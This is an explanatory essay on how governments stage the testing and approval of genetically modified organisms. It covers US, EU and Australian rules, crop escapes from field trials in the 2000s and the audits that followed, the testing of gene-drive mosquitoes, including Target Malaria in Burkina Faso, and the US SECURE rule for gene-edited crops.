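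APHIS opened notification to most plants in 1997, over the objections of about a third of commenters. Critics argued that performance standards are harder to enforce, and that crops such as sunflowers, radishes, rice and rapeseed can cross with wild relatives in the United States. APHIS replied in *Genetically Engineered Organisms and Products* (1997) that both routes require the same degree of confinement, but that for a permit its staff receive and evaluate the detailed methods for each trial. That is true, but evaluating the methods is most of what a reviewer can do before a trial starts. With notification, the government relies on the developer's judgment and on inspections.

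APHIS did accept that a tree too young to flower in the first year of a trial may flower in the fifth, when the original precautions no longer work. It therefore limited each notification to one year and made developers of longer trials renew it.

Australia requires a license for any intentional release, and it licenses field trials as "limited and controlled" releases. The 2007 amendments set separate rules for assessing field trial applications. Because a field can't be enclosed by laboratory barriers, the Regulator requires confinement measures suited to the trial's size and scope.

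### Permission to sell

A developer that wants to sell a GMO in Europe applies to the authority of the country where the product would first go on the market. The application includes results from earlier research releases, inside or outside Europe, and must take account of the variety of places where people would use the product. The authority has 90 days to write an assessment. If it favors approval, the other governments and the European Commission, the Union's executive, have 60 days to object. Unresolved objections go to the Commission and a committee of member states. The deadlines add up to less than a year, but they exclude time spent waiting for any further information requested.

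Consent covers the whole Union and lasts at most ten years. To renew it, the developer must submit its monitoring results. A government that later gets new evidence of risk can restrict or ban the product on its own territory until the Union decides. A 2003 regulation created a separate route for food and feed, including crops grown for them, but applicants on that route must still meet the directive's environmental requirements.

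An American developer petitions APHIS to stop regulating the plant. According to APHIS's *Petitions*, the test is whether the modified plant presents no greater risk than the unmodified one. The petition has to contain the reports from the developer's field trials and anything the developer knows that counts against its case. If the developer knows of nothing, it has to write "Unfavorable information: NONE" and sign. The public has 60 days to comment, and APHIS has 180 days to answer the petition. The agency can also extend an earlier decision to a similar plant, which resembles the familiarity test of 1989.

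Under the petition rule, approval does not expire and requires no monitoring, whereas a European developer must return to the regulator within ten years with evidence from actual use.

Australia allows something like the American outcome, but only after a licensing stage. A commercial release needs a license, which may carry conditions. The Regulator can later add a licensed dealing to a public GMO Register if satisfied that anyone could do it safely without a license holder's oversight. This order lets the Regulator use experience from licensed releases before giving up control.

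### How far the step-by-step principle binds anyone

The European directive puts the step-by-step principle in recital 24 and its call for field tests in recital 25. Recitals are the numbered statements at the start of a European law that explain its purpose, and they don't create duties on their own. According to von Kries and Winter, an authority therefore can't treat the step-by-step principle as a separate condition of approval, but it can use the principle to interpret the binding articles, including those on what a developer has to submit and how to judge the risk.

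National laws differ far more than one might expect for such a widely shared idea:

| Jurisdiction | Where the principle appears | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | In the gene technology act itself | A binding condition of approval; Switzerland has a similar rule |
| European Union | In the recitals | A guide to interpreting the articles |
| Germany | In a procedural regulation | Risk assessments must draw on experience from earlier steps |
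| China | In the rules on trials | Three named stages, with vague criteria for passing them |
| United States | In guidance from the 1986 Coordinated Framework | General advice on how to conduct research |
| Brazil | Nowhere | None |

Von Kries and Winter conclude that the principle failed to make China, the United States or Brazil as cautious as the European Union. This is weak evidence about actual safety, because they compared legal texts rather than what reviewers in each country accepted, used European precaution as the standard, and were working on a project funded by Germany's nature conservation agency. They may also understate how cautious the American system is, since a petition there must include field trial reports even though no statute mentions steps.

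China has the most explicit sequence of trials, but its criteria for moving from one trial to the next are loose. Adding stages does not make a country more careful if it never settles what evidence a developer needs to advance.

### The four minimum demands

For Europe, von Kries and Winter derive four demands from the directive. An authority may reject an application that fails any of them.

1. The developer submits data on the parent organism, the modified organism and its effects on people, animals, plants and the environment.
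2. It submits an environmental risk assessment, with enough basic test results for the authority to see what kinds of harm are possible.
3. It carries out further tests if the authority asks for them and the assessment gives real grounds to suspect a particular harm.
4. It analyzes the uncertainty in all its test results.

The developer carries the burden of proof throughout, but the limit in the third demand means the authority needs a reason for each extra test. Without that limit, the burden would be endless, because a determined official can always think of another way a plant might do harm.

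A developer also can't excuse a missing safety measure by arguing that the science isn't ready. The earlier steps are meant to develop that science, and if more research is necessary, the authority has to refuse. This is strict, but a looser rule would reward developers for choosing organisms that nobody knows how to test.

Officials often waive further studies on the ground that the remaining risk is "negligible" or "tolerable". Von Kries and Winter propose accepting a remaining risk only if a benefit balances it. That benefit would be scientific progress during trials and more environmentally friendly farming once the product is on the market. Their proposal seems too narrow, because a crop that made food cheaper without helping the environment would apparently count as having no benefit.

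### When "no harm seen" is evidence

Applicants often argue that a plant has been through several trials and nobody noticed any harm. Von Kries and Winter accept this argument only when an earlier step tested for the harm in question. Otherwise the lack of observed harm proves nothing, because no rule ensures that anyone carried out the right test.

A little probability shows why. Let *h* be the chance, before a trial, that a plant causes a certain harm. Let *d* be the chance that the trial would reveal the harm if it were real. If the trial ends and nobody has noticed anything, and false alarms are ignored, then:

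**remaining chance of harm = h(1 − d) / (1 − hd)**

Suppose *h* is 10 percent. If the researchers used a method that would catch the harm 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of harm to about 1 percent. If the method would catch it half the time, the chance falls to about 5 percent. If they measured only yield and the harm is to soil life, *d* is practically zero and the chance stays at 10 percent, even after fifty more trials of the same kind.

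The American dispute of 1997 was about much the same issue. Some critics said that APHIS had no "hard data" on environmental effects. The agency answered that all the evidence so far, including developers' monitoring reports, indicated that the trials had been safe, and that the critics were ignoring the observations of people who knew the plants well. Those observations are some evidence of safety, since an expert walking through a field would spot a sick or weedy plant, but they are much weaker evidence when the possible harm is a gene moving into wild plants a kilometer away.

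The small scale of field trials also limited what anyone could learn from them. One worry about virus-resistant crops was that viral genes in the plant might combine with an infecting virus to make a new one. APHIS argued that this was very unlikely in a field trial, partly because the chance of a rare event depends on the size of the sample. More than 95 percent of trials of such plants had covered less than five acres. This is a good reason to think the trials were safe. But if such an event happened once per 100,000 acres each season, a five-acre trial would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing it, while a million acres of the commercial crop would produce about ten a season. APHIS did agree that more research might be useful once a developer asked to grow such a crop commercially.

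Developers may also cite other people's studies. Von Kries and Winter would allow this if the study used the same GMO under similar conditions and with similar methods, requirements that follow from Europe's case-by-case rule. Applicants often ignored these requirements in the dossiers they analyzed, though the article gives no count. Applicants must also submit everything they learned about risk at earlier steps, favorable or not, even results that don't relate to a particular suspicion.

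### Predicted and unpredicted effects

European law requires two kinds of monitoring once a GMO is on the market. Case-specific monitoring checks a prediction in the risk assessment. General surveillance looks for harm that nobody predicted.

The assessment of a maize plant that makes an insect poison might predict that some pests will evolve resistance. For case-specific monitoring, the developer could collect larvae from the fields every year, feed them a fixed dose of the poison and see whether more of them survive. The developer knows in advance what to measure, how often, and what result would suggest resistance. Flat survival would be fairly strong evidence that resistance has not spread among the pests sampled.

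General surveillance has no such target. The developer might ask farmers whether they have seen anything odd, or look through existing counts of birds and butterflies. The directive also allows the developer to use routine programs that monitor crop varieties, plant protection or veterinary products. If butterflies decline, the cause could be the maize, the weather or a new pesticide, and someone has to investigate further. If nobody reports anything, the chance that the surveillance would have detected a subtle effect, the *d* in the formula, may still be small. But of the two methods, only general surveillance could detect an unexpected effect. The directive requires it in every monitoring plan, and requires case-specific monitoring only where necessary.

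Von Kries and Winter argue that an authority must refuse a product, rather than approve it and rely on monitoring, when there are real grounds to suspect a harm and the developer could have tested for it earlier. Their reasoning fits the purpose of the stages, since a field trial covers a few acres that the developer can dig up, while a commercial crop may be growing in several countries by the time monitoring detects a problem. The directive's preamble says only that "means should be sought" for retrieving a GMO after a severe problem.

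### Tests for the next stage

Von Kries and Winter also found that neither European nor national law lets an authority order a test whose only purpose is to inform the next stage.

Suppose a developer wants to field-test a plant whose pollen could carry its new gene to neighboring farms. The authority can require a wide border of other plants to catch the pollen, because that makes the trial safe. The distance the pollen would travel without the border then hardly matters to the trial, so the authority has no basis for ordering the developer to measure it. But that distance matters a great deal once farmers grow the crop without borders, and better confinement may mean that the trial reveals less about how the crop will behave then.

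The directive asks developers to report trial results with later products in mind, but it doesn't require them to find out more than they happened to learn. There is a case for this limit, since many plants in field trials never become products, and a developer could spend a lot of money answering questions about a sale that never happens.

The authority can still demand the missing data when the developer applies to sell the crop. Von Kries and Winter therefore suggest non-binding guidance on which tests to do at which step. This seems a modest remedy for a serious gap, but it would warn developers in time. A developer that first hears of the pollen question when it applies to sell the crop has to run another season of field trials or persuade the authority to decide without the answer.

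## 2000 to 2015: escapes from field trials and audits of the regulators

A staged system assumes that an organism stays where its current stage allows. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) lists six cases since 2000 in which regulated engineered crops got into the US food or feed supply, or into crops meant for it. Third-party testing found four, government inspectors found one, and a developer found one itself. GAO also concluded that nobody knew how many engineered plants had escaped into the wider environment.

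The table shows three of those cases and two others in which engineered plants or their genes turned up outdoors where they should not have been.

| Case | Stage | Who found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarLink maize | On sale, for feed only | A laboratory working for environmental and food safety groups | About two years after approval |
| ProdiGene maize | The season after a field trial | USDA inspectors | About a year after planting |
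| Creeping bentgrass | Field trial | EPA scientists | The same season |
| LibertyLink rice 601 | Field trials; never on sale | A third party's tests | About five years after its last known planting at a shared research site |
| Glyphosate-tolerant wheat | Field trials; abandoned in 2005 | A farmer | Eight years after the trials ended |

### StarLink and ProdiGene

Aventis CropScience engineered StarLink maize to make a bacterial protein that kills the European corn borer. In laboratory tests the protein withstood heat and seemed hard to digest, so some people might have been allergic to it. The tests did not settle the question, and in 1998 the EPA granted a split registration, which let farmers grow StarLink for animal feed and industrial use but barred its sale as human food.

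This required people to keep apart two kinds of maize that look the same. Maize pollen blows into neighboring fields, leftover seed sprouts the next year, and grain from many farms passes through the same trucks and silos. Some farmers admitted selling StarLink for food, and others said they hadn't known where their grain would end up. *When and Why to Consider Bioconfinement*, a chapter of a 2004 National Research Council study, concludes that failure was inevitable without very stringent procedures. The chapter was written afterward, but people in the grain trade would already have known about all of these routes in 1998.

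In September 2000, traces of StarLink maize were found in taco shells. StarLink made up less than 1 percent of the US maize crop, but food companies recalled more than 300 products. Economists estimated that producers lost $26 million to $288 million in revenue that marketing year. The Congressional Research Service's *Unapproved Genetically Modified Wheat Discovered in Oregon and Montana* reports that Aventis paid over $120 million to settle lawsuits. Nobody proved any harm to health. The EPA stopped granting split registrations and began requiring developers of insecticide-producing crops to supply a quick test for the inserted gene.

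In 2001, ProdiGene planted fields in two states with maize engineered to make a protein for a pig vaccine, then failed to monitor them properly. In 2002, USDA inspectors found maize plants that had sprouted from leftover seed among the soybeans now growing there. In one state, the USDA destroyed 155 acres of ordinary maize that these plants might have pollinated. In the other, the soybeans went to a grain elevator before ProdiGene had removed the maize plants, and were mixed with other harvests there. The USDA had about 500,000 bushels destroyed.

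Regulators can fairly claim this case as a success, since they found the problem and stopped the soybeans before anyone sold them. ProdiGene paid a $250,000 fine, reimbursed the department for the soybeans and accepted outside audits of its trials. In 2004 inspectors found another possible release from one of its trials. Under a 2007 settlement the company agreed never to apply for another field trial.

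### Bentgrass pollen

Creeping bentgrass is much harder to confine than maize. It lives for years, its pollen travels on the wind, and it has wild relatives across much of the United States. The Scotts Company wanted to sell a glyphosate-tolerant version for golf courses and lawns, and grew about 400 acres of it in central Oregon.

In *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass* (2004), Lidia Watrud and colleagues at the EPA measured how far pollen from the engineered grass spread. They set out potted "sentinel" bentgrass plants around the area, then collected seed from these and from bentgrass already growing wild. They grew the seed, sprayed the seedlings with glyphosate and tested the survivors for the engineered gene. Most of the crossing happened within 2 kilometers downwind, but they found the gene in seed from sentinel plants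 up to 21 kilometers away and wild plants up to 14 kilometers away.

A small plot would probably not have revealed these distances, since so few pollen grains travel 20 kilometers and fertilize a plant. In 2006 Jay Reichman, Watrud and colleagues reported wild plants carrying the gene that were established up to 3.8 kilometers beyond the edge of the growing area. They found only nine among some 20,000 plants sampled, but removing those nine would not solve the problem, because nobody knows where the rest are.

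Scotts had also let its grasses flower when they should not have, exceeded the permitted acreage and lost records. In 2007 it agreed to a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum. That year a federal court found no evidence that the USDA had considered whether the trials might significantly affect the environment before it decided to skip an environmental review. Judges had found much the same fault with NIH over ice-minus.

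### Rice and wheat that nobody could trace

Bayer CropScience never sold LibertyLink rice 601, which tolerates a herbicide. In 2006, traces of it appeared in Cheniere, an ordinary long-grain variety. A research station affiliated with Louisiana State University had grown both between 1999 and 2001, but USDA investigators could not determine whether the cause was seed mixing there, cross-pollination or something else.

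Japan banned US long-grain rice, and European testing rules effectively ended sales to a market that had taken up to 10 percent of US long-grain exports. An environmental group estimated that this escape and the escape of a second Bayer rice together cost $741 million to $1.285 billion worldwide. The group had reason to choose high numbers, but its estimate was not absurd, since Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay up to $750 million to settle with US rice growers.

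The USDA responded in November 2006 by dropping its controls on 601, because the plant closely resembled a rice it had already approved. The approval may well have been scientifically sound, but it came after the rice had entered the food supply.

The wheat escape came to light by chance in spring 2013, when a farmer in eastern Oregon sprayed a field with glyphosate and some wheat plants survived. The farmer took samples to Oregon State University, and a scientist there alerted APHIS. Monsanto had tested glyphosate-tolerant wheat in about 100 field trials in 16 states, but never on this field. It had dropped the project because it feared that the Canadian and Australian wheat boards would not accept the wheat.

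Food Business News' *U.S.D.A. closes investigation of bioengineered wheat in Oregon* describes 291 interviews and more than 100 samples from businesses that had handled the same seed or the farmer's grain. After 16 months, APHIS released 12,842 pages that did not identify a cause, according to Agri-Pulse's *USDA stumped in probe into unauthorized GE wheat found in Oregon* (2014). Monsanto's chief technology officer suspected sabotage by activists, but investigators declined to endorse that theory, as WGBH's *GMO Wheat Investigation Closed, But Another One Opens* (2014) reports. Sabotage, a mislabeled bag and a dirty truck are all possible causes, and eight years after the trials there was probably little evidence left to choose between them.

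APHIS called the Oregon wheat an isolated occurrence. But in July 2014 it opened another investigation, into a different Monsanto wheat growing at a Montana research center that had hosted trials from 2000 to 2003. The commercial damage was small this time. Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases for a few months, and Monsanto paid about $2.4 million to farmers and growers' associations, plus legal costs.

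The farmer's herbicide happened to reveal the engineered gene because the gene made the wheat resistant to it. If the trait had been drought tolerance, the plants would have looked like any other stray wheat. The spray would have killed them, or they might have grown for years without anyone knowing they were engineered.

### What the auditors found

The USDA Office of Inspector General had already examined how APHIS supervised such trials. For *Controls Over Issuance of Genetically Engineered Organism Release Permits* (2005), its auditors visited 91 sites in 22 states. They found that developers were mostly following the rules, with 13 violations at 11 sites, but that APHIS's supervision had much more serious problems.

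APHIS often did not know where the trials were. Most of the permit applications the auditors reviewed gave the company's business address as the planting site, and none of the 28 notifications identified a field. Some companies didn't have the locations readily available either. One supplied locations for about 350 trials and said it had no planting or location records for about 1,000 more.

After the ProdiGene affair, an APHIS official promised that inspectors would visit every site growing pharmaceutical crops five times in the growing season and twice in the following one. The auditors checked 12 pharmaceutical and industrial sites planted in 2003, and only one had received all five visits. At a site from the year before, the grower's records listed the field as fallow, as the rules required, but the grower told the auditors that it had held soybeans until they were cut down the day before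 the visit. This was the same mistake that had put ProdiGene's maize among soybeans a year earlier, and APHIS had not inspected this site that season.

Inspections were the main check on notifications, which covered nearly all trials, but inspectors completed only 485 of the 906 requested. The auditors wanted APHIS to review written plans before each trial, citing a 2001 APHIS study that found some plans might be inadequate. APHIS refused, saying it knew these crops well, but its failure to complete the inspections weakened that argument.

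APHIS also published a violation rate of 1.6 percent as evidence that its monitoring worked. It had divided the violations by all the trials it had authorized, including some that nobody planted and many that nobody inspected. GAO later used a sounder denominator and found violations in about 4 percent of inspected permits and 2 percent of completed notification inspections from 2005 to 2007. Those rates are still low, but inspectors checked records and looked at the plants, and did not routinely test the surrounding vegetation for engineered genes. A clean inspection therefore gave some evidence about containment measures and records, but very little about whether pollen had spread engineered genes. The EPA had left most inspections to the states and did not collect figures on how many permits they inspected.

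Control was weakest at the end of a trial. Without APHIS's knowledge, one company's growers stored more than half a ton of a pharmaceutical crop for 15 months in one state and 1.4 tons for 17 months in another. Elsewhere, engineered plants and their produce sat in a compost pile for up to six months while rats fed on them. APHIS required trial crops to be unable to regrow but set no deadline for destroying them.

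APHIS also could not make a developer prove that it could pay for a cleanup. In 2002 a company went bankrupt while the site of its pharmaceutical crop trial still needed monitoring. The company had never paid the grower, who agreed anyway to watch for volunteer plants, which sprout from leftover seed.

The USDA Office of Inspector General audited APHIS again in 2015. It found that APHIS had not carried out three of the 28 recommendations from 2005, and that three of its other fixes had proved inadequate or lapsed. Among 599 approvals from the 2013 fiscal year, developers had failed to report 14 plantings and had reported 39 late. Six of the late reports arrived more than a year after planting, when there was no crop left to inspect.

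Some of the delay was understandable. APHIS proposed new regulations in 2008, received conflicting comments bearing some 88,000 signatures, and withdrew the proposal in 2015. But the auditors had first asked in 1994 for a proper system to track inspections. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) again called on the USDA to improve its oversight and to learn more about the effects of unintended mixing.

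### Several barriers at once

The National Research Council's 2004 committee expected any single barrier to fail sometimes, so it wanted developers to plan confinement while designing the organism, use several methods together, train permanent staff to run them and have the whole system audited. Powledge reports in *NRC warns on GMOs again* that the methods could be physical and chemical as well as biological. One committee member expected biological methods such as sterility to usually be the third choice, because they are costly and complex.

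The arithmetic is attractive. Suppose a maize trial relies on distance, a late planting date and plants that make no pollen, and that each method fails in one season out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one season out of a million:

**1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000**

But suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody sows the wrong bag of seed in an ordinary field. That mistake bypasses all three barriers, so the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000, and a fourth barrier around the trial would hardly reduce it.

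Something similar happened at Syngenta, in another of the six cases GAO lists. The company mislabeled containers of an unapproved maize, Bt10, as its approved maize Bt11, then bred from the seed and sold it. Farmers may have planted Bt10 on as many as 37,000 acres over four years. Isolation distances are useless once the company itself is selling the seed. A genetic test of each seed lot before it left the building would have helped as a second barrier, because such a test does not depend on the label being right.

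### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

Even a perfectly confined trial can miss an effect that depends on how farmers use the crop. To look for such effects, the British government paid from 1999 for the Farm Scale Evaluations, which tested herbicide-tolerant beet, maize and oilseed rape on working farms. The industry voluntarily held off commercial planting in the meantime. This arrangement got around the gap in European law on tests for the next stage.

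Researchers split each field in two. The farmer grew an ordinary variety on one half with the usual weedkillers, and the engineered variety on the other half with the weedkiller it tolerated. Farms differ widely in soil, weather and weeds, and comparing two halves of the same field removed much of that variation. The researchers used about 60 fields or more for each crop, which gave them a good chance of detecting a 50 percent difference in the numbers of common plants and animals.

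The results for the spring-sown crops appeared in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 2003. The engineered beet and rape had fewer weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies than the ordinary crops. Engineered maize had more weeds than ordinary maize. The differences came from the weedkillers, particularly how well each one worked compared with what farmers had used before, and not from any toxic effect of the inserted gene.

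A small trial could hardly have shown this, because butterflies cross a small plot in seconds, a few sites cannot average out the differences between farms, and a trial designed to test the plant may not reproduce the way farmers spray. These trials were large, and the wildlife to be counted had been chosen in advance.

In 2004 the British government opposed growing the beet and rape as they had been managed in the trials, and accepted the maize with conditions. The maize result was less secure, because many of the ordinary maize plots had been treated with atrazine, a weedkiller that Europe was about to ban. People also disagreed about whether having fewer weeds counts as harm, since farmers want to get rid of weeds but many farmland birds live on the seeds. The government had to decide how much the change in weeds mattered, because the trials could only measure its size.

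### Did the stages work?

The argument that they did rests on how little harm followed. US agencies found no damage to human or animal health from any of the six releases into food and feed, and the USDA said the escapes outdoors had not harmed the environment. Four of the six involved plants very similar to ones regulators had already reviewed. An industry spokesman, quoted in the Cornucopia Institute's *Auditors recommend agencies look into economic impacts*, argued that years of safe cultivation proved the original approvals right and that revisiting them was pointless.

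Early review of Monsanto's wheat limited the damage when confinement failed. The FDA had finished a voluntary safety review in 2004, nine years before the Oregon farmer found the wheat, so officials could say at once that it was safe to eat. Most of the measured cost came from buyers who would not accept unapproved grain, however safe it was.

The critics' case rests on how people found the six escapes, and it is stronger than that number suggests. Traders test rice and maize because a rejected cargo costs them money. Nobody has a similar reason to test roadside grass or soil insects, so most known cases are ones that somebody stood to lose money on. In 2008 the three US agencies had no coordinated program to look for unwanted effects of engineered crops already on the market. GAO recommended one, but the EPA and the FDA replied that they saw no need for more monitoring. The lack of observed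 harm is therefore more reassuring about sudden illness in people than about slow changes in wild plants.

Reviews of whether a plant was safe to eat seem to have worked reasonably well, but the confinement of field trials does not. If so, regulators should assume a plant will escape and review its safety before they allow the first outdoor trial, rather than waiting until the developer wants to sell it. The FDA took a step in this direction in 2006, when it invited developers to submit new proteins for a voluntary food safety check while their crops were still in trials. It had completed seven of these checks by 2008. They did not cover plants that make drugs, such as ProdiGene's maize, for which the USDA still relied on wider buffer zones, separate machinery and more frequent inspections.

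## 2015 to 2026: organisms built to spread, and disputes over what needs a permit

A gene drive is useful only if it spreads through a wild population, whereas everyone involved in the escapes of the 2000s agreed that the plants should have stayed where they were. In 2015 researchers showed that they could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to build gene drives in yeast, fruit flies and mosquitoes. CRISPR also let plant breeders alter a crop without leaving foreign DNA in it, so governments had to decide again which plants need a permit.

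### How a gene drive spreads

A gene drive is a genetic element that more than half of an organism's offspring inherit, compared with about half for an ordinary gene that the parent carries in one copy. In the usual CRISPR design, the drive contains the genes for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and for a guide RNA, a short molecule that directs Cas9 to one site. In the cells that become eggs or sperm, Cas9 cuts that site on the partner chromosome, which lacks the drive. The cell repairs the cut using the intact chromosome as a template and copies the drive in the process, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

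Let *q* be the share of chromosomes in a population that carry the drive, and *c* the fraction of cases in which the copying works. If the animals mate at random and the drive neither helps nor harms them:

**share in the next generation = q + c × q × (1 − q)**

For an ordinary gene, *c* is zero and its share of chromosomes stays the same. If *c* is 90 percent, a drive that starts on 1 percent of chromosomes reaches 99 percent in ten generations. Starting on a hundredth as many delays this by only about seven generations, which is a matter of months for mosquitoes. Planting less maize makes a trial safer, but a smaller release of a drive like this one mostly just delays the spread.

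Real gene drives may spread less well than the formula predicts. Many harm the animals that carry them, and mutations can change the target site so that the enzyme no longer recognizes it. Some designs spread only if the released animals exceed a threshold share of the population. But a researcher can't count on any of these limits to end a trial.

Malaria is the main reason to accept such a risk. Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads Africa needs data on gene edited mosquitos* gives the World Health Organization's estimate of 610,000 deaths in 2024, with Africa bearing 95 percent of the burden. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides, and nets and spraying need funding every year. A drive could reduce the number of mosquitoes or stop them from carrying the parasite, and it would keep working without repeated releases.

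### Phases for an organism that may not come back

Two bodies have set out how to test gene drives in phases. The committee behind the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine's *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) adapted an earlier World Health Organization (WHO) scheme for engineered mosquitoes, and WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) updated it. The combined sequence is:

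- **Phase 0, preparation.** Researchers set their goals, safeguards and thresholds for success in advance. Only the American committee counts this as a phase.
- **Phase 1, the laboratory.** They test whether the drive works, whether it stays stable over generations and how well the animals survive and breed.
- **Phase 2, limited field tests.** They repeat the tests in large outdoor cages, or release animals where geography or climate should stop them from spreading.
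- **Phase 3, open releases.** They release animals in a series of larger trials and measure the effect on disease or on the wild population.
- **Phase 4, surveillance.** They check that the drive still works and look for effects that nobody predicted.

The thresholds are meant to determine whether a project advances. In a made-up example, the American committee asks for more than 95 percent uptake of the drive in the target species, a population decline of more than 60 percent, and less than 1 percent interbreeding with related species over ten generations. If the drive also worked in the related species, 1 percent interbreeding would be more than enough to start it spreading there, though the same rate would be reassuring for an ordinary gene.

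WHO acknowledges that this sequence may break down after Phase 1 for drives built to spread widely and persist. Researchers may instead have to make "a sequence of expanding releases", which makes the laboratory tests and risk assessment before the first release especially important. GeneConvene Virtual Institute's *How will mosquitoes with gene drive be tested?* also describes a continuum of releases. A regulator could refuse the second release, but the refusal might be irrelevant if the drive had already spread from the first. Regulators therefore have to get most of the evidence that staged outdoor trials normally provide from other sources.

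Cages are the most obvious substitute. According to Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?*, a drive that interferes with reproduction wiped out captive mosquitoes within 8 to 12 generations in a small laboratory study, and in 2021 it worked in large cages in Terni, Italy. These results are strong evidence that the drive can spread and crash a population, but much weaker evidence about what happens to predators or competing species when the mosquitoes disappear, because a cage contains few of either.

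An island is a real ecosystem surrounded by water. The American committee suggests using uninhabited islands as natural barriers, but a trial there couldn't show whether malaria declines, because there would be nobody to catch it. On a populated island, boats can carry the mosquitoes elsewhere.

Developers can also test a weaker version called a split drive, which separates the Cas9 gene from the guide RNA and so works only in animals that receive both. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2026) reports a locally engineered mosquito strain of this kind. It inhibited malaria parasites taken from naturally infected children, and passed on its modifications efficiently when a second strain supplied Cas9. Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* describes the plan to develop the two strains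 separately as a cautious, stepwise approach. Researchers can study the antimalarial trait alone before combining it with the part that makes it spread. The two parts could in principle recombine into a full drive, though the American committee considered this a remote possibility.

Other self-limiting strains carry no gene drive, and the modification fades unless somebody keeps releasing insects. Trials of these strains show how far modified mosquitoes fly, how long they live and whether they mate. Researchers can use these results to model how a drive would spread, but the model can include only the ecological interactions its builders thought of.

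A reversal drive would be a second drive that overwrites the first. By 2016 this had worked only in the laboratory, and even a successful reversal drive would leave Cas9 and a guide RNA in the wild population. The American committee wanted researchers to develop such methods before any field test, and suggested keeping a stock of unmodified animals to release afterward. Neither measure would undo the effects that losing the mosquitoes had already had on other species.

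WHO reports a proposed safety standard for the first field test of a gene-drive mosquito. The developers should have a well-reasoned case that the mosquito will do no more harm to people than ordinary mosquitoes of the same genetic background, and no more harm to the ecosystem than conventional mosquito control. Comparing the drive with what people do now is fair, since insecticides kill many harmless insects and doing nothing leaves people to die of malaria. But a drive that did as much harm each year as spraying might still be worse, because a village can stop spraying and may be unable to stop the drive.

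### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research consortium funded mainly by the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, began working in Burkina Faso in 2012. It planned to release two mosquito strains without a gene drive before asking to release one with a drive. The first strain consisted of sterile males, which don't bite.

The team released them in the village of Bana on July 1, 2019. Yao's *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*, an account by the field coordinator, reports that the team dusted about 14,850 males with colored dye. Some 6,400 were modified, and the rest were their unmodified brothers. Over 20 days, collectors recaptured 527 by sweeping nets through mating swarms and spraying insecticide inside houses. The modified males survived less well and moved less than their brothers. Monthly collections over the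 next seven months found no modified mosquitoes.

The trial did what a confined release should. The team predicted that the modification would disappear, looked for it with a suitable method and didn't find it. The team also practiced working with regulators and villagers. The survival data are less useful for the later stages, because a sterile male may be weak for reasons that don't apply to a gene-drive mosquito. Yao wrote that only mosquitoes with a drive would be able to control malaria, so the release of sterile males was always preparation for releasing those.

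The second strain produced almost only male offspring. According to Target Malaria, the national biosafety agency approved its release on July 11, 2025, and the environmental assessment agency gave a favorable opinion four days later. A health research ethics committee and the communities at the field sites had also agreed. On August 11 the team released about 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan.

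A week later the authorities told the team to stop. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*, reports that judicial police sealed laboratories and searched researchers and their cars for mosquitoes. Minutes of a later meeting with the science minister record that scientists felt "treated like criminals". On August 22 the research ministry announced that it had ended all the project's activities in the country. The scientists killed their remaining mosquitoes, and the government sent a team to spray the village.

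APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that a local coalition monitoring biotechnology had strongly criticized the release. Jonathan Kayondo, who leads Target Malaria's work in Uganda, was surprised by the halt because the team had every approval it needed. "They were not operating illegally," he said in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025). The ministry that ended the project also supervised the biosafety agency that had approved the release.

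This episode matters for how to design stages. The government could change its mind after a week only because these mosquitoes had no gene drive. It sprayed one village, and any survivors' modification should have faded over the following generations. If the government had turned against a release of gene-drive mosquitoes, it might have had no effective way to undo it. A reversible trial protects against political mistakes as well as scientific ones, and a country's first irreversible release probably needs firmer consent than a permit from one agency.

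It would also affect neighboring countries. Charles Mugoya, who handles regulation for Target Malaria in Uganda, said in Science Africa's *Regulatory Harmonization, Community Engagement Key to Malaria Gene Drive Rollout* that gene-drive mosquitoes "will not be confined to one region because they move". Burkina Faso borders six other countries, and a national permit system gives none of them a say in the decision.

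As of August 2026, nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito in Africa, according to Think Global Health. Target Malaria was still working in Uganda with strains that lack a drive and had no releases planned there. Equatorial Guinea was considering gene drives as part of its malaria strategy, in partnership with the University of California Malaria Initiative.

### The American trigger comes apart

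With gene drives, regulators have to decide what to do at each stage, but with gene-edited crops they first have to decide whether a plant should enter the stages at all. CRISPR can delete a few letters of a plant's DNA, a change that could also happen by chance or through conventional breeding. A regulator who looks at the finished plant may be unable to tell how the change came about.

Under the older US rules, regulation still depended on whether an engineered organism contained pest DNA. In 2016 the USDA told a researcher at Pennsylvania State University that it would not regulate a mushroom edited with CRISPR to resist browning, because the mushroom contained none. A plant with a harmless scrap of pest DNA still had to go through the full regulatory process.

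In May 2020 the USDA replaced these rules with the SECURE rule, which made regulation depend more on the product and less on how it was made. *USDA's SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) describes the two main exemptions, one for plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and one for plants whose combination of species, trait and mechanism the agency had already cleared. The agency reviewed the plant pest risk of any plant outside both exemptions, and required a permit only if it couldn't rule that risk out.

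Developers decided for themselves whether they were exempt, though they could ask APHIS to confirm it. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that the government would not know which products were reaching the market or whether they qualified for the exemption. A grain trade association feared trade disruptions, which was reasonable after what had happened with rice. Farm groups supported the rule.

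Self-determination was its weakest part. If breeders could have made the same change by crossing plants, that is a good reason to skip a long review, but not a reason for the government to have no list of such plants. The EPA compromised in 2023, when it exempted some plants that make their own pesticides but set up a notification process for them.

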